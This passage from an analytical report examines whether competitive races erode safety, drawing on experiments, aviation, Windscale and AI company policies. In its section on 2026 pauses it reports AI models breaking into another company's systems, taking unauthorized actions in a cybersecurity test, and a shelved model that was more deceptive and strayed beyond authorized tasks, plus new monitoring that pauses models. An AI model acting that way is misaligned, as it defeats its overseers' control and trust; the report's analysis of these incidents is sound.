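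The claim in the paper's title, that falling behind drives unsafe development, has less support. After a round in which both players had been safe, those further behind were more likely to turn unsafe, as the theory predicts for a runner-up trying to overtake. But this result was significant only when the researchers accounted for the player's first move. After a round in which a player had been unsafe, the estimates lean slightly the other way, with players who were ahead more likely to be unsafe again. One likely reason is that players prone to unsafe choices get ahead by making them.

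Every participant had a rival, and the incentive to beat that rival never changed. The experiment therefore cannot show whether the same people would have been more careful working alone, and the argument about race dynamics depends on that comparison. Setbacks also harmed only the player who caused them, who lost at most a few pounds. The results therefore bear on how people handle danger to themselves, rather than danger to others such as patients or pedestrians.

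### Language models in the same race

*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) ran the same game with seven language models, each playing against a copy of itself. The share of unsafe moves in the first five rounds ranged from 17 percent for GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, to 83 percent for Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, a small Google model. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5 made unsafe moves 22 and 33 percent of the time, respectively. People made them 56 percent of the time, and only one model, GPT-5.4-nano, was close to that, at 54 percent.

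Play also varied more from person to person than it did from game to game for most models. Pham and colleagues sorted the players' first five rounds into eleven common patterns of moves and positions. All eleven appeared among the human players, while every game by Claude Opus 5 fell into one of two. A model whose average matches the human average may still play quite differently, because the human average mixes people who are nearly always safe, people who are nearly always unsafe and people who copy their rivals.

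The level of risk changed some models' choices much more than it changed people's. Claude Opus 5 chose unsafe development in nearly every decision when the maximum risk was 10 percent and in almost none when it was 90 percent. This is the profitable policy for two players who always make the same choices as each other. An evolutionary version of the game, in which successful strategies spread, also predicts a sharp switch. In its main setting, players choose unsafe development 99 percent of the time at a maximum risk of 10 percent, 98 percent of the time at 60 percent and 2 percent of the time at 90 percent. People's choices were far from this prediction. Fernández Domingos and Han could fit the evolutionary model to their data only by assuming that players often pick strategies at random and respond only weakly to payoffs.

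Only some models reacted to their rivals. When Pham and colleagues tried to predict each player's next move, the rival's last move accounted for 48 percent of the predictive weight for people and 51 percent for Claude Sonnet 5, but only 4 percent for GPT-5-nano. In separate games with three to five players, adding competitors did not consistently make either of the two OpenAI models tested more or less safe. The payoffs also changed with the number of players, so those games are a poor test of the theory that races with more competitors are more dangerous.

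It is not clear how well the models understood the game. Pham and colleagues tested this in detail only on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model that was not one of the seven. It recalled the rules 97 percent of the time but worked out how a move would change the state of the race only 22 percent of the time. The seven models may well have done better.

Changing the prompt's description of a company's executive from the most cautious to the boldest raised unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. Among people, measured willingness to take risks made almost no difference. When researchers use language models as cheap substitutes for executives in a simulated race, the results may therefore reflect the wording of the prompts more than the way executives behave.

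### Scientists racing to publish

A few pounds in an online game may not motivate people the way a career does. Structural biologists, who work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins, race for credit and leave unusually good records of the speed and quality of their work. They deposit their results in a public archive called the Protein Data Bank, which scores every structure on the same measures of quality.

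Hill and Stein (2025), in *Race to the Bottom*, used these records to test whether competition makes science worse. They reasoned that important proteins attract more teams, so scientists working on them have more reason to fear that somebody else will publish first. They needed a measure of importance that a scientist could judge before starting, so they used facts such as the type of protein, the organism it came from and the number of earlier papers about it to predict how often other papers would cite each structure. They called this prediction the project's potential.

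To measure competition, they looked for pairs of teams that had worked on nearly identical proteins at the same time. They counted a pair as a race if the losing team had already deposited its structure by the day the winner's became public. They measured speed as the time between the X-ray experiment and the deposit. Their quality index combined three measures: how much fine detail the X-ray data captured, how well the finished model predicted data the scientists had set aside, and how many of the protein's chemical bonds had implausible angles. Scientists can improve all three by spending more time on the work.

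Hill and Stein then compared structures at the 90th percentile of potential with those at the 10th. The high-potential structures were about 60 percent more likely to be in a race, though only about one in ten were. Scientists finished them about two and a half months sooner, on projects that typically took 1.8 years from experiment to deposit. These structures were also about 0.7 standard deviations lower in quality, enough to move an average structure down to around the bottom quarter.

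To test whether important proteins are harder to work with, Hill and Stein allowed for the size of each molecule, which is a good guide to difficulty. The effect shrank by only about a tenth. They also compared projects by the same senior scientist, in case careless people were drawn to important proteins. The drop in quality was then about 0.5 standard deviations, and the difference in speed was no longer statistically significant.

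Their best check used publicly funded structural genomics groups, which care less about being first. Since the early 2000s, these groups have worked through large numbers of proteins to map the range of shapes that exist. They published papers on only 19 percent of their structures in the sample, compared with 83 percent for other scientists. The quality of their structures fell less steeply as potential rose, and they spent slightly longer on the more important proteins, while other scientists hurried. If difficulty alone explained the poor quality of important structures, quality should have fallen just as steeply for these groups. Racing therefore probably explains a good part of the drop, though perhaps not all of it.

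Hill and Stein also ran a survey experiment that randomly varied how competitive a project seemed. Scientists from several fields chose faster work and fewer quality checks when they thought competition was fierce. Survey answers are weaker evidence than what people do in a laboratory, but here the two agree.

These biologists cut corners for a much smaller prize than the one in many models of an AI race, where the winner gets everything. *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (Hill and Stein, 2023), an earlier study of the same archive, found that winners got more attention but that losing teams were only 2.6 percent less likely to publish.

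Other scientists later recovered most of the lost quality by solving the same structures again. A better structure usually requires a new experiment, which costs about $120,000, and Hill and Stein estimate the total cost since 1971 at between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion. A hospital can also replace a badly tested diagnostic system with a better version, but this does not help the patients whom the first version harmed.

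### Airlines after deregulation

Commercial aviation complicates the claim that competition always lowers safety. Until 1978, the US government controlled which routes airlines flew and what they charged. Congress then let them compete on both, and many people expected airlines to spend less on maintenance and training.

The US airline accident rate kept falling after deregulation in 1978. In *Profitability and Product Quality*, Rose (1990) studied 35 large US airlines from 1957 to 1986 and found that accidents per flight fell by about 7 percent a year, after allowing for differences between airlines, with no rise in risk after 1978. According to the Cato Institute's *Making Sense Airline Safety Debate*, Rose projected the pre-deregulation trend forward in other work and found that later accident rates were close to it or slightly below. The Cato Institute is a think tank that favors deregulation,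 but Rose's own figures support the point. Those figures leave out small commuter airlines, for which Rose lacked suitable data.

Airline deregulation changed the rules on fares and routes, but the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) kept enforcing the safety rules. Airlines could therefore compete by charging less or flying more often, but they could not legally skip the inspections that the FAA required. Askell and colleagues explain drug safety in much the same way.

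Rose's main finding was that airlines that made less money in one year had more accidents in the next. A rise of 7.6 percentage points in an airline's operating margin (its profit before interest and tax as a share of sales) was associated with a fall of about 7 percent in its accident rate, from 3.42 to 3.17 accidents per million departures for a typical airline of the early 1980s. The link was stronger when Rose compared each airline with itself over time, so it is less likely to be explained by some airlines having managers who were better at both profits and safety.

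For the smallest airlines in the sample, the same rise in margin was associated with roughly 14 to 19 percent fewer accidents, while for the largest there was no clear effect. There were too few accidents to prove from those figures alone that the groups differed, but reports of less serious incidents show the same difference much more clearly. Rose suggests that large airlines may find it easier to borrow in a bad year, or that the FAA may watch them more closely.

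Competition can therefore damage safety by weakening companies' finances, even if no company is racing to be first. But airlines can lose money for many other reasons, such as a recession or expensive fuel, and Rose warns that the results do not settle whether deregulation was a good idea.

BYU News' *BYU study finds unexplored link between airlines profitability and their accident rates* describes a later study by Madsen of 133 US airlines between 1990 and 2007. Airlines were safest when their financial results were either much better or much worse than in the recent past. Each 10 percent gap between an airline's results and its profit goal, in either direction, was associated with a 7 percent lower chance of an accident. If Madsen is right, the danger is greatest when managers are close to a target and a small saving could get them there. That would resemble a close race more than a struggle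 to survive. The result seems to conflict with Rose's finding that poorer airlines are less safe, although the two studies cover different periods and measure financial trouble differently.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing and Airbus share most of the market for large airliners, and an airline that picks one may stay with it for decades. In December 2010, Airbus launched the A320neo, a version of its best-selling jet with engines that burned less fuel. The following summer, American Airlines, which had long bought only from Boeing, agreed to buy hundreds of planes from Airbus. Boeing dropped the idea of designing a new aircraft and instead put larger engines on the 737, a model from the 1960s.

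The new engines changed how the plane handled, so Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down without the pilot's input. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time, and faulty readings set it off on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both planes crashed, and 346 people died.

The majority staff of the US House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure concluded in their final report of September 2020 that competition with the A320neo had put Boeing under tremendous financial pressure to cut costs and keep the MAX on schedule. For example, they reported that Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per plane if the airline's pilots needed simulator training before flying the MAX. That gave Boeing a strong reason to present MCAS as a minor change, and the MAX pilots' manual did not explain the system.

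The FAA was supposed to catch such problems, but it had delegated much of the checking to Boeing employees. The House staff cited a 2016 internal survey in which 39 percent of the employees who responded said they had felt undue pressure. The Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel of experts from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign regulators, also found signs of such pressure in 2019. It concluded that the FAA knew too little about MCAS to judge independently whether Boeing's assessment of it was adequate.

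Unlike some other inquiries, a committee appointed by the US Transportation Secretary considered delegation a sound part of a system with an excellent record. It reported in January 2020 that the FAA had followed its established process, and that certifying the MAX as an entirely new aircraft would not necessarily have made it safer.

Competition explains Boeing's hurry and its wish to avoid pilot training better than it explains the design of MCAS. The plane already had two of the sensors MCAS needed, and Boeing eventually fixed the software by making it compare them. Boeing's engineers had also assumed that pilots would recognize a failure and correct it within seconds. A company with no rival could have made the same mistake, but it would have had less reason to keep quiet about the new software.

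### The Windscale fire

States can also impose dangerous deadlines on themselves. Britain worked with the United States on the atomic bomb during the Second World War, but a 1946 US law ended the partnership. The British government then began its own program and built two reactors at Windscale, on the northwest coast of England, to make plutonium for bombs, according to the American Nuclear Society's *The legacy of Windscale Pile No. 1* (2025).

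The hurry affected engineering decisions early on. In 1950, managers found that the first reactor would run better with less metal in its core, and decided to trim the cooling fins on the cartridges that held the fuel. The workshop that had made the cartridges should have done this. But the schedule left no time to send them back, according to Lowry (2017), who draws on the official historian Lorna Arnold, so workers trimmed them at Windscale.

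In March 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb far more powerful than anything Britain had. Sun describes how the British government, which wanted to regain its influence in Washington, pressed its scientists to produce one too. That required tritium, a form of hydrogen, so the staff at Windscale began making it in reactors designed only to make plutonium.

On October 10, 1957, workers discovered a fire in the first reactor. They had been heating its graphite core to release energy that builds up when neutrons displace carbon atoms. The fire spread radioactive iodine, cesium and strontium over the surrounding countryside, and the authorities confiscated milk from 200 square miles, according to EBSCO's *England's Windscale Reactor Releases Radiation*.

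How far the arms race caused the Windscale fire depends on what burned first, and nobody is sure. Nuclear Engineering International reports that Arnold concluded it might have been a uranium fuel cartridge or one of the cartridges for making tritium. If it was a tritium cartridge, the link is direct, because the cartridge was in the reactor only to help develop a hydrogen bomb. If it was uranium, the case rests more on the general haste and on operators who did not understand their reactor well enough. The American Nuclear Society stresses excess heat in the graphite and human error, either of which could have occurred in a program with no rival. Even so, Windscale is better evidence about races than the crash of the V-22 Osprey, since its deadlines existed because other countries had the bomb, while the pressure on the Osprey program came from a funding deadline.

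Rivalry also affected what happened afterward. Harold Macmillan, the prime minister, kept the full official report secret for decades. He was trying to win back American nuclear cooperation, and an account of British mistakes would not have helped. A company that hides an accident from its customers has a similar motive. In both cases, others who run similar equipment can't learn from what went wrong.

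### Why some races did more damage

The FAA regulated the safety of both the airlines and Boeing. After 1978, airlines competed hard, but the FAA still set minimum standards for maintenance and training and inspected airlines against them. With the MAX, however, Boeing employees did much of the checking, and the FAA did not fully understand the part that failed. At Windscale, the organization that wanted the tritium also ran the reactors, and Britain had no independent nuclear inspectorate until after the fire. Safety seems to depend on whether somebody outside the race knows enough to object and has the power to cause a delay.

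The incentive to rush is also strongest when a short delay has lasting consequences. A biologist who publishes second has lost the credit for good, and Boeing stood to lose customers for decades. An airline that skips maintenance saves some money this year but gains no lasting lead, because its passengers can fly with someone else next month. Companies that sell AI to hospitals or police forces may be in either position, depending on how hard it is for buyers to switch.

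Failures also have to be visible. A plane crash is public, investigators look for its cause, and the airline faces higher insurance costs and possibly lawsuits. Passengers probably do less to enforce safety than one might expect. Savage, an economist who studies transport safety, notes that airlines rarely compete openly over safety, even though it may be the most important quality of a flight. Regulators, insurers and crews therefore have to do much of the enforcing. Flaws in a protein structure are much harder for a reader to notice, and most pilots did not know about MCAS until it failed.

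Financial pressure also seems to affect safety, at least at small companies. In Rose's study, small airlines had more accidents after financially bad years, while large ones did not. A start-up that will run out of cash before its clinical trial ends may cut the trial short even if no competitor is close.

These conditions come from a handful of cases, some famous because they ended in disaster. Races in which everyone kept testing properly lead to fewer inquiries, so the cases may make racing look more dangerous than it usually is. This problem affects the biology study least because it covers more than 20,000 structures, most of which nobody raced to finish. The study is also the only one that compares people who were racing with others who did the same work but had less reason to race.

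## How competition reaches the safety decisions of AI companies

Competition can shorten safety testing when a company hears when a rival will release a product, sets its own launch date to match, and gives its testers whatever time is left. If the testers ask for more time, an executive has to either delay the launch or refuse them. OpenAI's launch of GPT-4o in May 2024 is the best-known case in which people say all of this happened, and lawyers are still arguing about it.

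### The launch of GPT-4o

The most detailed account comes from the family of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. Their *First Amended Complaint* against OpenAI alleges that its chief executive, Sam Altman, learned in spring 2024 that Google would unveil a new model on May 14. OpenAI had planned to release GPT-4o later that year. Altman allegedly moved the launch up to May 13, which left one week for safety tests that should have taken months. He also allegedly overruled staff who wanted more time to look for ways the model could cause harm.

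Other sources support some of the family's account. The family takes the one-week figure from press reports. They also quote an OpenAI employee who said that staff planned the launch party before knowing whether the model was safe, and the company's catastrophic-risk team, which conceded that its testing had been "squeezed". Jan Leike, who helped lead OpenAI's research on controlling future AI, resigned within days of the launch and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". But none of these people, as quoted, says that OpenAI hurried because of Google's date, so that claim remains the family's allegation.

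*Kristie Alice Carrier v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) makes the same allegation and quotes the same employee, so it adds little independent support. By December 1, 2026, OpenAI faced 33 coordinated lawsuits, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* describes families still waiting to learn whether the law can hold the company responsible.

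In an April 2025 interview quoted in the complaint, Altman defended OpenAI's general approach by pointing to its track record and arguing that developers learn to build safe systems by releasing them and getting feedback "while the stakes are relatively low". This argument is reasonable for a product whose failures are minor and easy to see, but much weaker for someone in a mental health crisis, whose life may be at risk. ChatGPT also reached its users directly, with no hospital in between that might have run its own trial.

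More time might not have exposed the problem. When OpenAI published test results for GPT-5 in August 2025, it included new figures for the older GPT-4o. GPT-4o had a perfect score for handling requests for self-harm instructions when each test was a single message, but only 73.5 percent when the test was a longer conversation. The Raine family infers that OpenAI had originally tested GPT-4o almost entirely with single messages. If so, months of the same tests might still have missed the problem. Testers with more time might have thought of better tests, but the failure depended on the kind of tests OpenAI ran as well as the time it spent on them.

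OpenAI also changed the model's instructions five days before the launch. Under the old guidelines, ChatGPT had to refuse requests for content about self-harm. The new ones told it to give users space to feel heard and not to "change or quit the conversation". The family says OpenAI did this to keep people using the product. If so, the change was also an effect of competition, in this case for users' attention, and a later launch might not have prevented it.

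### Tests that cannot keep up

Frequent releases can leave less time for safety testing even when no rival has announced a release date. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* mentions reports that OpenAI had significantly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4. OpenAI wrote in its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a voluntary policy on severe risks, that it could now release better models more often and needed testing that could keep up. It runs automated tests on every model the policy covers and adds slower "deep dives", such as laboratory trials or attacks by human experts, when its safety advisers ask for them.

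Automation can cut a month of testing to one night without making it less rigorous. But some dangers can only be measured with slow tests. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to learn whether its models increase biological risks, and found that more powerful models are available by the time such studies end (Anthropic, 2026).

Competition can make safety evidence out of date even if no company drops a test, because new models can be released before studies of earlier ones finish. Anthropic could wait for each study to finish before releasing its next model, but its rivals would keep releasing theirs.

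### OpenAI's clause about rivals

Bengio and colleagues report that 12 companies published or updated plans in 2025 for managing the risks of more capable models. Because these plans are mostly voluntary, companies can write exceptions for competition into them.

OpenAI's policy covers three abilities that could cause severe harm: helping to make biological or chemical weapons, carrying out cyberattacks, and speeding up AI research itself. A model that reaches the "High" level in any of these needs adequate safeguards before release. But if another developer releases such a model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may "adjust accordingly the level of safeguards that we require". It must first rigorously confirm what the rival did, and then meet three conditions:

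- It judges that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- It publicly acknowledges the change.
- Its safeguards remain more protective than the rival's, and it shares information to support this.

The reasoning is that OpenAI prevents less harm by protecting its own model if a terrorist can already get help from an unprotected one. The third condition also guards against a race to the bottom. If OpenAI's safeguards rated 80 on some scale and a careless rival's rated 40, OpenAI could drop to 41 but no further, and the rival could not use the same clause to justify dropping below 40.

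Still, the least careful developer would then determine how careful everyone else has to be. The first condition is also easier for each company to meet separately than for all of them to meet together. If five companies each relaxed their safeguards and added 2 percent to the total risk, each could call its own share too small to matter, even though the total would rise by 10 percent. OpenAI also decides for itself what counts as a meaningful increase. An internal group makes recommendations, the company's leaders accept or reject them, and a board committee oversees the decisions.

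Elsewhere in the policy, OpenAI lists the risk from other companies' models among the things its safety advisers weigh when deciding whether its safeguards are good enough, but it does not repeat the three conditions there. A rival's carelessness could therefore affect an ordinary decision to release a model, and the public might not hear about it.

Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism as soon as OpenAI published it. The clause shows that OpenAI has planned for competition to affect its safeguards, but not that it has ever lowered one because of competition. It also has little to do with most sensitive uses, because OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A faulty sepsis detector that killed 40 patients would fall far below that threshold.

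OpenAI can use the clause to relax only those safeguards that the law does not require, because a voluntary clause cannot excuse a company from a legal duty. In its later *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers legal requirements such as the European Union's AI Act, OpenAI wrote that it would keep using the older policy alongside the new one.

### Anthropic's revised promise

Anthropic used to make a simpler promise. Under the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, it would pause development if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of danger, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains. In February 2026 it replaced this with commitments that depend partly on its competitors, which appear in an appendix to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026):

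| Situation | Anthropic's commitment |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has a highly capable model, and clearly no rival will have one soon | Delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, for as long as it believes it has a significant lead |
| Every rival with such a model has strong safety measures | Match or exceed their overall level of protection, and delay as needed to do so |
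| A rival has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

The table doesn't cover a close rival with weak safeguards, the situation that people who worry about races fear most. Anthropic has not promised to delay in that case, but it plans to keep some protections whatever others do, including its existing ones against people who want help making biological or chemical weapons.

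The first commitment closely resembles how the leader behaves in the model by Armstrong and colleagues, where the leader can be only as careful as its lead allows. In the second, Anthropic offers restraint to rivals that also show it. Both depend on Anthropic knowing how capable and careful its rivals are, but the company concedes that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in.

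Anthropic gave competition as a main reason for easing its safety restrictions. It argued that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong protections, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer could no longer do useful safety research. One executive told TIME that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead", as quoted in Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

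This argument depends on whether the company that pauses is more careful than the ones that continue. If it is, its pause could leave the most dangerous work to less careful companies. But every company can believe it is the more careful one, and if they all do, none will pause, even when each should. In Gan's model, a single company that slows down does lower the total risk, though by much less than a common rule would.

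Anthropic also gave reasons other than competition. It wrote that its thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but it could not show that the risk was high either. It also wrote that the political climate had turned against regulation, and that some of the protections it might need later might be impossible for any company to achieve alone. It cited, for example, a RAND report which found that security against the most capable state hackers was not currently possible and would probably require help from national security agencies.

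How much Anthropic gave up is debatable. An Anthropic insider, writing in a personal capacity in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, pointed out that the company could always revise its policy, and that earlier versions warned it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. Anthropic said it had not yet had to choose between pausing and keeping up. In April 2026, it clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it thought that appropriate (Anthropic, 2026). However, being free to pause commits Anthropic to less than being required to pause, so rivals deciding whether to hold back have less to rely on.

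The earlier policy may also have made competitors more careful. Within months of its publication, OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies, and some companies later copied the kind of filter Anthropic uses to block help with biological weapons. Anthropic calls this a "race to the top". In Fernández Domingos and Han's laboratory race, players also tended to copy their rivals' last move, whether safe or unsafe.

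### When companies held back

OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some model training in summer 2026, even though they had an obvious reason to hurry. Both were reportedly preparing to sell shares at valuations of around a trillion dollars (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*). OpenAI paused some training for two weeks after several of its models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, during an internal test. Anthropic paused the training of unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents, including one in which its Claude Mythos 5 model took unauthorized actions during a British government cybersecurity test.

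OpenAI and Anthropic also spent money and staff time on new controls. OpenAI introduced monitoring that alerts its safety and security teams to worrying behavior within 30 minutes and pauses the model if they cannot resolve the alert in that time. Anthropic had moved about 150 engineers from products to security since April.

These pauses show that competition does not make slowing down impossible. They are weaker evidence against the more ordinary claim that competition discourages slowdowns, because both companies stopped only after something had gone wrong. They also stopped at roughly the same time, so neither gave the other a long head start. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Nolan that the industry needs predictable pacing that outsiders can verify, "not just ad hoc decisions to slow down".

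A decision not to release a finished model is a more direct test of how competition affects safety decisions. In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because it fell short of company standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026). The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within authorized tasks. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

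In this case, testers apparently found a problem and executives gave up a launch date because of it, which is the reverse of what the Raine family alleges about GPT-4o. But a model that deceives users and exceeds its instructions is also a bad product, and customers would probably have noticed. The decision therefore shows less about what OpenAI would do if a model endangered only people who weren't its customers.

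Moonshot, a Chinese developer, accepted a lower test score to prevent harm to outsiders. It removed material about cyberattacks from the training data of its Kimi K3.1 Pro model, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). This lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 percent. The previous model had scored 33 percent, so Moonshot gave up about a sixth of the improvement it could have had. The sacrifice was real but limited, and few ordinary customers choose a model for its skill at hacking.

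Bengio and colleagues report that several companies released new models with extra safeguards in 2025 because tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. Anthropic said the burden of its safeguards was manageable. Companies seem willing to add safeguards when the burden is modest and everyone agrees that the danger is serious.

### Why one company could not slow down alone

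On July 28, 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". More than 1,200 people signed it (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). The signatories included Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta.

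The signers asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools for deliberately pacing AI development, should that become necessary. They did not ask anyone to slow down at that point. They were especially worried about AI systems that design their own successors faster than people can understand or control. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signers, said they wanted the option of a slowdown rather than a pause.

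AI companies said that none of them could slow down alone because of "intense competitive pressure", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. Experts told Nolan that the companies therefore wanted a neutral, government-backed body to verify any slowdown and hold everyone to the same rules.

OpenAI and Anthropic then each paused some training within weeks, without any such body. This does not quite contradict the statement, because a company can survive a pause of a few weeks, particularly when its main rival is also pausing, and still be unable to survive a year-long slowdown. But the pauses suggest that companies have more room to act alone than their executives sometimes imply, and it is convenient for executives to believe that they can't stop unless everyone does.

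Axios set out the case against slowing down. Roughly 40 percent of the stock market depended on investors' hopes for AI, so a slowdown could hurt people outside the industry. American companies and officials also feared that China would take the lead, since freely available Chinese models were catching up. An agreement among American companies would not remove that fear, which is one reason the signers asked for an international effort.

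In early September, Anthropic promised to say more within weeks about how it would help coordinate the pace of development. Amodei's proposal followed that month, when all four of the biggest AI companies endorsed a slower pace. Critics objected that the proposal would protect the companies already in front. The Chinese newspaper Global Times interpreted the American companies' proposals in much the same way.

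Whether a slowdown protects incumbents depends on whom it binds. If it slowed every company, the leaders would stay ahead, and inspections and paperwork would cost small companies a larger share of their budgets. But if it limited only the most advanced models, the leaders would be giving their competitors a chance to catch up. In its February policy, Anthropic recommended that outside bodies judge the safety arguments of all relevant frontier developers but spare smaller ones unnecessary burdens. That is some evidence against the charge of protecting incumbents, although Anthropic gives up nothing until somebody writes the rules. A plan can benefit the companies that propose it and still make the public safer.

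Max Tegmark, who founded the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, makes almost the opposite complaint. In Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows*, he said that AI companies had spent years stalling any broad regulation, and that the race might not have escalated if they had pushed to turn their voluntary promises into law. "It's their fault that we have the race condition in the first place," he said. Both complaints could be true of a company that resists rules while catching up and welcomes them once it leads.

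### What a panel of experts expects

People outside the companies also rank competition among the most serious problems. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a late 2025 survey of 272 experts on 24 risks from AI. The survey used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read each other's reasons and may then change their answers. One of the risks was "competitive dynamics", the study's term for races among developers or states.

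The experts rated the harm they expected from competitive dynamics over five years at 3.49 on a scale from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic), assuming companies and governments carried on as usual. This tied with dangerous AI capabilities and with AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks for the highest score of any risk. On average, the experts gave competitive dynamics a 16.6 percent chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030, such as more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses.

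The experts put the chance for competitive dynamics at about 7 percent if governments and organizations made pragmatic, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks, down by more than half. The estimates for dangerous capabilities and for weapons and cyberattacks each fell by a little under half, from around 21 percent to 12. Saeri and colleagues warn that a risk with a high estimate has more room to fall, but competitive dynamics started lower than both and still fell by a larger proportion. The experts may therefore see racing as unusually fixable. They may also have had quite different policies in mind, since the researchers deliberately kept their description of those efforts short.

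These numbers summarize opinions, and the researchers do not present them as measured frequencies. The opinions are also not independent of the research on AI races. Many of the study's authors were on the panel, and the authors include The Anh Han, who worked on several of the race models and experiments, and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who helped start the debate in 2018. The risks also overlap, so a company that rushes out a model capable of designing weapons could count under competitive dynamics, dangerous capabilities or both.

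When all the experts chose the three risks that worried them most, competitive dynamics was not among the five most common answers. Perhaps they thought a race makes other dangers worse, and chose those dangers instead.

The experts held AI developers and governments most responsible for dealing with the risks, and thought users and the wider public were most exposed to them. Saeri and colleagues see a collective action problem among developers.

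### Separating competition from other causes

In most of these cases, the company had several reasons for its decision. Anthropic revised its policy because of competition, but also because of ambiguous tests, the political climate and the difficulty of implementing the protections. It was also in a dispute with the Pentagon at the time. OpenAI stopped treating political persuasion as a severe risk in its 2025 policy, saying that persuasion did not fit its definition of severe harm. That may have been its real reason, even though the change might look like a way to speed up releases.

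Cautious decisions have mixed causes too. The pauses of 2026 followed break-ins that had embarrassed the companies and alarmed their staff, shortly before they hoped to sell shares. The US government was also intervening more. Nolan reported that it had suspended two Anthropic models for several weeks and made OpenAI delay the full release of GPT-5.6. An executive in August 2026 might have slowed down because the danger looked greater, because the government might step in again, or because investors dislike scandals. These pressures could have outweighed competition even if it was as strong as before.

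Better records would help separate these causes. For each launch, researchers would need to know the original release date and test plan, which tests staff finished, which problems remained open, and when the company learned of its rivals' plans. They could then look at cases where a rival unexpectedly moved its launch. If testing shrank right after these changes, and not at other times, competition would be the likely cause.

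They would also need a comparison group, as Hill and Stein had in their study of biologists. For AI, they might compare a company's products in crowded markets with its products in markets where it has no close rival.

OpenAI promises to publish the scope of its testing for major releases. If it also published the scope it had planned, outsiders could see what it had cut. The lawsuits over GPT-4o may reveal internal records of this kind for that launch and show whether Altman knew Google's date when he chose his own.

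## How military rivalry affects the testing of AI

The US military has explained in public orders why it is hurrying, while companies rarely write down that they shortened a test because of a rival. This makes it easier to trace how the military's beliefs about adversaries lead to deadlines and how officials gain the power to waive requirements. It is much harder to find out which tests anyone skipped as a result, and whether skipping them caused a system to fail.

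The military also buys AI, so its hurry can make its suppliers hurry too. The race models leave out the military's role as a buyer.

### From a belief to a deadline

On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth sent senior commanders an AI strategy for the Department of War (2026), the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense. He wrote that military AI would be a race for the foreseeable future, "and therefore speed wins". He told them to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

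Hegseth did not define "alignment". He may have used the word as AI researchers do, but in a memo to a large bureaucracy it could also mean agreement among offices. Under either meaning, officers who are unsure whether to wait now have an instruction to go ahead.

Hegseth did not name any country or describe any foreign weapon in the strategy, though its classified annexes may do so. He wrote that the United States already leads its adversaries in the military use of AI. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, a leader can be more careful the further ahead it is, and Leopold Aschenbrenner hoped that the United States would use some of its lead to be more careful. Hegseth wants the military to extend its lead instead. That could make sense if the lead is small or unlikely to last, but he did not argue that it is.

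Some of the military's hurry comes from competition between American companies. Hegseth ordered officials to get the latest models to the armed forces within 30 days of their public release, and made this a main criterion for future purchases. Officials must therefore keep pace with what the public can use, whatever China has. If OpenAI brings a launch forward by a month to beat Google, the Pentagon's 30 days also start a month sooner. A supplier that wants three months to test its model for military work will look worse than a rival that asks for three weeks.

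The target covers routine office work as well as warfare. One official boasted that AI could draft a report to Congress in five hours instead of 200, according to *Pentagon boasts of using AI to write reports mandated by Congress* (2026). An officer can reread such a draft before sending it. But one of the strategy's seven "pace-setting projects" develops AI agents for work ranging from campaign planning to strikes, where a mistake may be impossible to undo. Hegseth did not set a longer timetable for models that would do this work.

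He also told officials to measure how quickly they deploy AI, how much people use it and how much it helps their missions. He did not ask them to count errors or accidents, although a system that often failed would presumably score badly on helping missions. Project leaders have to report their progress every month, so their superiors soon learn of delays, but not of flaws that nobody has looked for.

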